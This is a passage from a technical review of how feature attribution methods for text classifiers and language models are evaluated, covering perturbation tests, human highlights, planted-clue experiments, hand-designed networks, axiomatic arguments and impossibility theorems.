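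The test is not redundant in such a case either. There are about 77 million ways to remove eight sentences from a prompt of 40, far too many to try on a large model. An attribution method can be used to select one of them, and a single run of the model shows whether removing those sentences works. A perturbation test that repeats this over many prompts gives a sound reason to choose one method over another for that job.

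Asking which words a model relied on doesn't specify how to change the text, so the researcher has to choose a change to run the test. On SST-2, switching between deleting and replacing words reversed the order of leave-one-out and Marg.

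## Can human annotation or planted clues supply the right answer?

If researchers already knew which words a model relied on, they would not have to choose between deleting and replacing them. Some researchers try to find out by asking people to mark the words that matter. Others construct the data so that only certain words can determine the label.

### Human highlights

Comparisons with human judgement are sometimes informal. Ju and colleagues cite a paper that showed heatmaps for "used to be my favorite", a phrase from a Yelp review. The paper presented its own method as superior because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, as a reader would. Several studies make a quantitative comparison by scoring attributions on how well they match the single-word sentiment labels in the corpus behind SST-2, which also has labels for whole sentences.

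Both kinds of comparison measure plausibility, and an experiment on RACE shows how far plausibility can be from faithfulness. RACE is a reading comprehension dataset in which each item has a passage, a question and four possible answers. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model that answered 65.7% of the items correctly, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model still gave its original answer on 64.0% of items (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of the others), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. When the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence usually fell by less than 0.1.

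A person highlighting the important words would surely include the question, but for many of these items a faithful attribution might give it almost no weight. The experiment shows that the model often did not need words that people regard as essential. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because the question and the passage may have supported the same answer, as "superb" and "wonderful" did in the earlier example.

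Ju and colleagues still see some value in human highlights. Most attribution methods never use human annotations, so when their scores match what people marked, the match presumably comes from the model. A match would then be evidence for the method, even though a mismatch would not be evidence against it. But a match is evidence only if the method isn't itself biased towards the kinds of words people mark. Kamp and colleagues found that methods explaining the same model differed in how often they selected nouns, stop words and punctuation, so a method's scores could match human highlights partly because the method is biased towards content words.

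### Text whose source is known

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe a word that a classifier probably used but a human annotator did not mark as evidence. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the 20 Newsgroups corpus, 11 of them in posts about electronics. One attribution method marked the name as evidence for that topic.

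They therefore created test inputs for which they knew roughly where the evidence was without annotation. They trained classifiers on ordinary newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews, shuffled the sentences of the test documents, and joined ten sentences at a time into "hybrid documents". If a classifier classifies a hybrid document as electronics, the word that the attribution method scores highest should come from an electronics post. Unlike in a deletion test, every sentence remains grammatical, although the document makes no sense.

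Their other test uses unmodified Wikipedia sentences. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is right, the attribution method should give the highest score to the subject, such as "children" in "the children with the telescope are home".

The table shows how often each method's highest-scoring word was correct for LSTM classifiers. It also compares the methods with human judgment, using newsgroup posts for which an annotator had listed the relevant words. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network in proportion to what each neuron contributed. LIMSSE, which the paper introduced, is a version of LIME that fits its linear model to stretches of one to six words.

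| Method | Hybrid newsgroup documents | Words listed by people | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

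The same three methods lead in the first two columns, so evaluating with human word lists would have favored the same methods as evaluating with the hybrid documents, despite cases like "Kolstad". The LSTM probably used many of the words that people would choose to classify posts by topic.

LIMSSE scores highest on both topic tests but does poorly on verbs, where its score of 0.67 is hardly better than the 0.66 from always choosing the word just before the verb. Poerner and colleagues expected this, because a method that processes six words at a time can't detect a link between a verb and a more distant subject. Scores also depend on the type of network. On the newsgroup documents, the gradient norm scored 0.25 for the LSTM but 0.79 for a convolutional network.

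The answer key for these tests has errors. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues argue that such errors make the absolute scores unreliable but not the comparisons between methods. That is true only if the errors affect all methods equally. A method that correctly gives "few" the highest score fails on this sentence, while a method that prefers nouns may pass. Such errors could easily explain the gap between 0.79 and 0.83, but would not easily explain the gap between the gradient norm (0.25) and LRP (0.79).

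### Planting a clue

For one film review classified by BERT, the word "eastwood" received the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, point out that a developer who suspected the model of associating names with a label could not tell from this whether the suspicion was right. They tested the methods on clues that they had put into the data themselves:

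1. Choose a clue. The simplest is a pair of invented tokens, one for each label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and change the copy's label to match the token. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
4. Check that the model trained on mixed data uses the clue.
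5. Score the words of new texts that contain the clue, and see whether the clue comes first.

The check in step 4 uses test texts that all contain a clue. The model trained on mixed data should be almost always right, and the model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Every model trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, and every model trained on the original data scored 50%. Adding the copies reduced average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

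A model could still use both the clue and a review's own sentiment when they point to the same label. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts whose clue contradicted the original label, and they got very similar results.

The researchers also tried clues made of two tokens, because real shortcuts often involve several words. Earlier studies had found that BERT models largely ignore the rest of a film review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone carries no information about the film. In the "token in context" clue, an invented token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" clue, both tokens are always present and their order determines the label. To make sure that no single token was enough to predict the label, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the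 labels.

The table gives precision, the share of the top-k tokens that belong to the clue, where k is the number of tokens in the clue. Each range covers three datasets: SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient norm, LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
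| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient × input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, BERT | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient norm is nearly perfect at finding planted clues on BERT, although other researchers had called it unsuitable because it has no sign. A method can find a clue without a sign if it is sensitive to the right tokens. This is consistent with the results of Koenen and Wright, who successfully used the plain gradient to identify relevant variables in tabular data.

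On the LSTM, the gradient norm usually finds only one of the two tokens in a two-token clue. For the token-in-context clue in toxic comments, a reader would have to go down the ranking to the 26th word on average to find both. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, but they did not test this.

An attribution method can find a simple clue but miss a slightly harder one, so testing only single tokens can overstate how well it works. Gradient × input found the single token every time on the LSTM, but its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35 when the token depended on context.

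Small implementation choices also affect precision. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its norm reduced precision from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the best baseline depended on the dataset. With the single-token clue, a padding baseline scored 0.79 on SST-2, compared with 0.71 for a baseline of mask tokens, but on IMDB the scores were 0.28 and 0.99. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

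### Making the clue unavoidable

A model may ignore even a perfectly reliable clue if the rest of the text provides enough evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* rules out this possibility by randomizing the labels before planting the clue. Each two-class example keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that ignores the clue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original text carries no information about the new label, so a model with high accuracy must be using the clue.

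The text experiment used beer reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A BiLSTM with attention, much like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter used, reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

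This is clearer evidence against attention than a low correlation with gradients, because it doesn't use another attribution method as the standard. It also fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the recurrent network is the cause, since the model may still have access to the article when it attends to some other word.

In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half did not. When the first half held the clue, the relevant articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points across training runs. In one run, attention fell almost entirely on the relevant articles, so anyone who tested only that model would have concluded that attention works.

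The same study tested five attribution methods on image classifiers, using artefacts such as watermarks as the clues. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its total score inside the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. A correct attribution would have placed nearly all of its score there.

The image tests also revealed a problem with clues that appear in only one class. If only positive images have a watermark, a model can label an image negative because the watermark is missing, and the correct attribution is then to the empty place where the watermark would have been. The methods were often better at marking a watermark that was present than the place of a missing one. The problem is worse in text, because a missing word has no place in the heatmap. If a filter marks a message as spam because it lacks a greeting, scoring the words it does contain cannot show the reason.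 Changing the articles avoids this problem, since reviews of both classes contain an article that reveals the label.

### A network with weights set by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that designing the data is not enough, because a model can reach perfect accuracy using only part of a planted clue. They trained an image classifier on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects in the centre. An attribution method that correctly left out the centre would have scored lower, because the designed answer included those objects.

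To solve this, they set the weights of a 17-layer image network themselves, so that it counts the pixels of each colour and chooses the most common one. Every image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background. Pixels of the winning colour count for the decision, pixels of the other colours count against it, and background pixels don't matter. They also made the network give unpredictable outputs for colours it wasn't designed to handle, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

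They ranked eight attribution methods by how well each found the pixels of the winning colour, and by insertion and deletion tests that replaced pixels with black. The table shows four of the eight.

| Method | Rank against the designed answer | Rank on insertion | Rank on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Deep-SHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 |

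Integrated Gradients ranked first on both perturbation tests, insertion and deletion, but second to last against the designed answer. Across all eight methods, the ranking against the designed answer had a correlation of 0.02 with the insertion ranking and 0.47 with the deletion ranking, so a method's insertion score was almost useless for predicting how well it found the right pixels.

The low rank of Integrated Gradients doesn't apply to every version of the method, though. The ranked version appears to have used black as its baseline, which looks almost the same as the dark grey background but triggers the unpredictable behaviour. With the true background colour as its baseline, the method passed the researchers' test for faithfulness. The insertion and deletion tests also used black, so the method may have done well on them because it used the same wrong colour. This would be another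 example of Ju's point that a method benefits from resembling the test.

Zhang and colleagues also attribute the poor performance of the perturbation tests to unfamiliar inputs. When they removed the network's unpredictable behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. But they calculated these figures against all the coloured pixels, not just those of the winning colour, so the change in the answer key may account for part of the increase.

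The experiment used images and a convolutional network, and language models may behave differently. It also had a correct baseline because the designers chose one, whereas a sentence has no equivalent of a background colour to use as a baseline. The designed network computes a count, in which pixels don't interact, so we can't use it to choose between methods that divide interactions differently.

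### Language models with seven billion parameters

With generative models, researchers can test attributions without planting clues, because some words in a sentence can only depend on certain earlier ones. Serrano (2024) used this in a University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, to test whether the kind of test sentence affects which method looks best. The thesis compared gradient × input and the gradient norm on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo.

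Two sets of sentences tested grammar. In each sentence, a verb had to agree with its subject despite a distracting noun in between, so the known evidence was the subject and any other words that marked its number. One set came from BLiMP, a collection of sentences with carefully controlled grammar that are often nonsensical. For the other set, each model generated its own sentences, which Serrano checked. These were far more predictable to the models, so comparing the two sets shows whether unfamiliar text changes the result. A third set tested knowledge with sentences that named a book and its main character, since a model must use the title to name the right character.

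The table shows how much of the ranking a reader has to go through, on average, to reach the first piece of evidence. Lower values are better.

| Model and test sentences | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BLiMP | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2, own grammar sentences | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, books | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
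| Mistral, own grammar sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, books | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo, BLiMP | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| OLMo, own grammar sentences | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| OLMo, books | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The gradient norm beats a random order on grammar for Llama 2 and Mistral, but not convincingly for OLMo. Serrano concludes that the recommended method is the same for familiar and unfamiliar sentences. This is clear for Mistral but less so for Llama 2, where the two methods are nearly tied on the model's own sentences.

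On books, the gradient norm is worse than a random order for all three models, even though the grammar results supported choosing it for Llama 2 and Mistral. The book sentences were longer, but Serrano split each set into a shorter and a longer half and found that length did not explain the reversal. She takes the reversal as evidence that a test should use the same kind of information as the intended application.

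The results may also differ because the scores explained different kinds of output. For grammar, they explained the difference between the singular and plural forms of the verb, while for books they explained the character's name alone. As the earlier examples with logits showed, changing the output being explained can change the ranking. The book results also come from few sentences, with only 38 in one of the three sets. They show that a method that does well on one test may not do well on another, but they don't show that the kind of knowledge is the reason.

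### What a planted answer leaves open

A planted clue determines which tokens should come first but not how to rank the rest. Two methods that both rank a single-token clue first have perfect precision. But if the text has 20 tokens and their rankings of the other 19 are unrelated, their expected Kendall's τ is 0.10. Most of the disagreement that Neely and colleagues measured with τ could therefore persist between methods that pass every planted-clue test.

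A planted clue also doesn't show how to divide credit. A researcher might insert the same clue twice, with either copy enough to determine the label. If the model uses both copies, they are as interchangeable as "superb" and "wonderful", and leave-one-out gives both zero. A researcher who counts both copies as correct answers will conclude that leave-one-out fails, although its scores are accurate. Counting them that way favours one definition of importance over another. Bastings and colleagues used two-token clues, which raise a similar question about how much credit each token deserves, but precision doesn't depend on the answer.

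Evidence may also be more spread out in ordinary text than in these tests. A planted token is new to the model and determines the label alone or with one other token. A real review may contain many weak signals, some of which contradict each other. A method could be excellent at finding one decisive token but poor at weighing ten mildly positive words.

Researchers who use planted clues mostly make narrower claims. Bastings and colleagues want to help developers find shortcuts, where only the top of the ranking matters. They recommend the gradient norm to people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. For other models and other kinds of shortcut, they offer only their testing procedure. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* similarly recommends a "dry run", in which developers first train a model that must use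 a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. Zhang and colleagues use their designed network to detect unfaithful methods, but they don't treat passing the test as proof that a method is faithful.

These defences are reasonable. If a method can't find a token that completely determines the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence, provided that its baseline and other settings were suitable. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because attributions are most useful for finding clues that nobody has thought of, which may not resemble the planted ones. Developers who already suspect a particular clue can simply run the model with and without it and compare the outputs. Planting several kinds of clue makes the test more informative. On the LSTM, for example, none of the four methods Bastings and colleagues tested always found both tokens of a two-token clue.

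## Could one method serve as the standard?

Neely and colleagues asked whether any one attribution method can act as the standard for judging the others. They doubted it, because explanations depend on the task, the model and the context, and because a method's results depend on which test researchers apply. The evidence from perturbation tests and planted clues supports a more explicit version of their doubt:

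1. A method can be the standard only if researchers know that it is faithful.
2. They can know this only by testing it.
3. Every test already assumes a particular meaning of "importance".

Passing a test shows only that a method measures importance in the sense the test assumes. Someone who means something else by "importance" has no reason to accept the method as the standard.

The third premise is clearly right about perturbation tests, where the researcher has to choose between deleting and replacing words. It is less clearly right about tests that use planted clues, because nearly every definition of importance ranks a token first if that token alone determines the label. But the definitions agree only in such easy cases, so researchers can use planted clues to rule out methods but not to choose among those that pass.

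The second premise may have an exception. If only one method satisfied the requirements that everybody accepts, a mathematical proof of that could replace a test.

### The case from axioms

Such requirements are called axioms. Four of them matter most here:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- **Linearity:** if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two models.
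- **Symmetry:** two words with interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** a word that never affects the output gets zero.

The phrase "not good" shows how these axioms can leave only one answer. The logit for "positive" was 0 with no words, −0.5 with "not", 2 with "good" and −2 with both. We can write this as the sum of three simpler models. One outputs −0.5 whenever "not" is present, another outputs 2 whenever "good" is present, and the third outputs −3.5 only when both are present. Dummy and completeness assign the full −0.5 to "not" in the first model and the full 2 to "good" in the second. The two words are interchangeable in the third model, so symmetry and completeness give each of them −1.75. By linearity, each word's score must be the sum of its scores in the three models, which is −2.25 for "not" and 0.25 for "good". These are the Shapley values. The same argument works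 for any number of words.

The claim for Integrated Gradients covers a different set of candidates, called path methods, which collect gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. For $f = x_1x_2$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 before raising $x_2$ attributes the whole output to $x_2$, because $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is zero. Raising $x_2$ first attributes everything to $x_1$. Both paths satisfy completeness but violate symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only path that always respects symmetry, which makes the method unique among those that use a single path. Averaging the attributions from the two paths with corners also respects symmetry and gives the Shapley values.

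Two methods can each be the only one that satisfies the axioms because the axioms apply to different objects. In $f = x_1^2x_2$, the two words are interchangeable when each is fully present or absent. Shapley values use only those cases, so symmetry requires them to give the words equal scores. Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between, where the words are not interchangeable, so symmetry doesn't require equal scores from it. The axioms don't determine which of the two objects to explain or which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

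Lyu and colleagues treat axioms as at best necessary conditions for faithfulness, so violating one can show that a method is unfaithful, but satisfying all of them can't show that it is faithful. They consider some axioms reasonable and reject others, so not everyone agrees on which axioms to require.

### What a complete score leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what someone who sees only the scores can conclude about the model's behaviour. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They use a narrow form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions $f_j$, one for each feature, then feature $j$ must get the score it would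 get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the score:

$$s_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

Here $X_j$ is the feature's value in the baseline, which can be a single reference input or a distribution of inputs. The only information the score contains about the function is how its value at the input compares with its average value over the baseline.

Consider two hypothetical loan models that use only income, in thousands. The applicant earns 50 and the baseline is 0.

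| Income | 0 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Income gets a score of 1 in both models, although a rise to 55 helps the applicant under A and hurts under B. A user who knows only the score has to treat the two models alike. If the user answers "a rise hurts" with probability $t$, the answer is right with probability $1-t$ for A and $t$ for B. Bilodeau and colleagues call the lowest probability of a right answer over all models of the first kind the specificity, and the lowest over all models of the second kind the sensitivity. They prove that for any rule based on the scores,

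$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores makes both values 0.5, which achieves equality. In this sense, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing. This result concerns the worst case over a large class of models, and it doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong half the time in practice.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near the input and bend elsewhere, as model B does. Neural networks with ReLU units normally satisfy this second condition. Linear models don't, and most methods give the right answer for them.

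*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that a single explanation of one prediction reveals nothing definite about a model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. In the loan example, knowing that the model is linear would rule out B.

Whether the theorem applies to text depends on the question. It covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features, so it can apply to a word's embedding. They add that the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. The theorem doesn't directly cover deletion, because a word that can only be present or absent has just two values. But attribution scores can still fail to show what a deletion would do. Integrated Gradients and Shapley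 values both give "superb" and "wonderful" 0.5 each when either word alone raises the output by 1 and adding the other changes nothing. They give the same scores when each word adds 0.5. Deleting only "superb" leaves the first model's output unchanged but lowers the second's by 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem concerns the worst case, so they also give an average-case result. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they state that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. The main text puts a condition on the baseline average of $X^n$ but not on that of $X$, and the result seems to need both. For example, with $n = 2$, an input of 1 and a single baseline value of 0.9, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. The bound holds if the baseline values average zero.

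They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. One task was to determine whether raising a feature would increase the output, and the other whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the right answers by varying one feature at a time around its actual value and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random on images.

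Some of the failures on the first task may come from how the experiment used the scores. A high enough score for a feature was treated as a prediction that raising the feature would help. According to the paper, other researchers use scores this way. In a linear model with weight $w$ and the average as baseline, the score is $w$ times the feature's distance from the average. An applicant with a below-average income then gets a negative score for income even if more income always helps. This rule would be close to random even for a linear model, although anyone who also checks which side of the average the applicant is on can work out the right answer from the score. The problem disappears when the baseline is the lowest possible value, which may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average. The theorem doesn't depend on this rule.

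Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always distinguishes models that respond to sufficiently small changes in a feature from models that don't, while complete and linear methods have no such guarantee. In the loan example, the slope is +0.02 for A and −0.02 for B. But the plain gradient can fail on questions about larger changes, so the theorem doesn't make it the standard either.

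This theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, and it does not depend on those methods disagreeing. Every such method gives the same score to the models in the proof, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients can agree perfectly and still leave the user unable to tell those models apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misstates the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

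The summary better fits the theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which claims that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its proof relies on the Rashomon property, the existence of equally accurate models that rank the features differently. This is a problem for rankings meant to hold across several models, but LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree about a single trained DistilBERT model.

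### Approximations with different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a different reason to doubt that a universal standard exists. They show that eight methods all do the same thing, which is to approximate the model $f$ near the input $x_0$ by a simpler model $g$, in practice a linear one:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

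The neighbourhood $Z$ determines how the input varies, $\xi$ is one such variation, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ there. The weights of $g^*$ are the attribution scores. The table shows seven of the eight methods.

| Method | How the input varies | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small random shifts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random shifts | Slopes |
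| Gradient × input | The whole input shrinks by a tiny amount | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input shrinks by any amount, down to zero | Slopes |
| Leave-one-out | One feature at a time becomes zero | Changes in output |
| LIME | Random sets of features become zero, with more weight on copies near the input | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features become zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

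DeepLIFT does not fit the framework, and neither do methods that discard the gradient's sign.

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each possible $g$ has a largest error over all inputs, and $d$ is the smallest of these largest errors. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d$. They prove this by taking the input where the explanation is most wrong and using the straight line from $x_0$ to that input as the new neighbourhood. If the model is itself linear, one explanation can be right everywhere, so $d$ is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

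This theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, but that may be on an input nobody cares about. It also doesn't show that another method would do better there. Still, it is easy to find cases where the best explanation changes with the neighbourhood. For the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, a slope of 0.034 is right for tiny changes, while 0.993 is right for the whole step from 0 to 1. Anyone who proposes one of these numbers as the standard has to say which change it is for.

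Han's theorem guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem is stronger in this respect, because it shows that complete and linear scores can fail in the specific neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets, one about life expectancy by country and one about home equity loans. They changed the features that each method rated as least important and measured how much the model's output changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. This matches Ju's finding, from other data and other methods, that a method does better when it resembles the test.

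They also propose a principle for choosing between methods. If the model is itself linear, the explanation should recover it exactly. With continuous features, the plain gradient passes because it returns the model's weights, while gradient × input fails because it returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. But that product is the feature's contribution to this particular output, which is what many users want to know. The principle is useful for anyone who wants the weights, but like the tests, it assumes a particular meaning of importance.

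For text, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or leave-one-out when features are either present or absent. When a feature can take many discrete values, such as when any word in the vocabulary could replace the current one, they find none of the eight methods suitable and recommend designing a new one.

### A comparison on text

These theorems show what can happen, and the experiments in both papers leave out text. The most direct evidence on text comes from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets, and graded each attribution method on five properties:

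- **Human agreement:** how well the scores match words that people marked.
- **Confidence indication:** how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- **Faithfulness:** how quickly performance falls as a mask token replaces the highest-scoring words, from 0% to 100% of the text.
- **Rationale consistency:** whether two models with similar internal activations on a text also get similar scores for it.
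- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts with similar activations in one model also get similar scores.

The gradient-based methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at ReLU units. Atanasova and colleagues reduced each to one number per word in two ways, by averaging over the embedding dimensions and by taking the norm. The other methods were LIME, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values.

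The table shows the method with the highest average over the five properties, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the gradient-based methods in it used the norm.

| Model | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME (0.809) | Plain gradient (0.687) | Gradient × input (0.754) |
| CNN | Gradient × input (0.881) | Plain gradient (0.796) | LIME (0.681) |
| LSTM | Gradient × input (0.820) | Gradient × input (0.685) | Guided backpropagation (0.720) |

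Four different methods rank first at least once. LIME is the most erratic of them. It ranks first for BERT on e-SNLI, but for the LSTM on film reviews it scores 0.233, below the 0.343 for random scores.

The ranking also depends on how much each property counts. LIME, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values were best at indicating confidence. Atanasova and colleagues expected this because all three measure how the output changes when words are missing. Human agreement makes up a fifth of the average, but it measures plausibility, so someone interested only in faithfulness would weight the properties differently.

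The results are more consistent on faithfulness alone, where a gradient-based method with the norm comes first in all nine cases. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best overall, and this is probably the strongest evidence for a single standard. It is also a partial exception to Ju's objection, because leave-one-out did much worse even though it removes words, as the test does, and so should have had an advantage.

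Some results weaken the case for gradients. For BERT on film reviews, the best method scored 49.05 and random scores got 49.26, where lower is better, so no method clearly beat chance. Results also depended heavily on how the gradients were combined into a single number. For BERT on e-SNLI, gradient × input scored 37.05 with the norm and 56.98 with the average, slightly worse than the 56.05 for random scores. The averaged version gives the same ranking as the usual dot product, so the name "gradient × input" covers both the winner and one of the worst methods. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out differences between words, but the plain gradient did about equally well either way, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

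Most importantly, other tests favor different methods. For the LSTM, the norm of the plain gradient was among the most faithful methods on all three of their datasets. But for an LSTM on Poerner's hybrid newsgroup documents, it did little better than picking a random word and far worse than layer-wise relevance propagation. The datasets and networks differ, but someone who had adopted the gradient norm as the standard because of the first result would have judged layer-wise relevance propagation unfaithful in the second test, even though it did better there.

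Lyu and colleagues surveyed over 110 explanation methods and found that faithfulness results from different studies are often incompatible. They attribute this partly to studies relying on a single evaluation, sometimes one with doubtful assumptions. Using several evaluations, as they recommend, would show which conclusions depend on the test. But when two tests favour different methods, researchers still need a reason to trust one test over the other, and the most obvious place to look for one is the purpose of the explanation.

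### A standard for a stated question

Defenders of a standard can reply that the objections apply only to a universal standard. If a user specifies exactly which change to the input matters to them, there is a correct answer. For example, if they want to know how much the output falls when a particular word is removed, the leave-one-out score measures exactly that and needs no further test of faithfulness.

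Both theoretical papers accept a version of this reply. Han and colleagues hold that looking for the best explanation is futile without a stated neighbourhood, but that once it is fixed, along with the loss and the type of simple model, the best explanation is the one that fits there. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model on the relevant inputs. As an example, they consider whether a model responds at all when a feature moves by up to $\delta$. Suppose that a response means a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$, and that the model's slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ runs on random values in that range, a user can avoid false alarms completely and detect a real response with probability

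$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs are enough to reach 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

The reply seems correct, but it concedes that a standard for one question doesn't apply to another. Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with leave-one-out, for instance, then tests only whether attention predicts the effect of deleting a single token. Their results show that it does so only weakly in a BiLSTM. This finding is useful, but it is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

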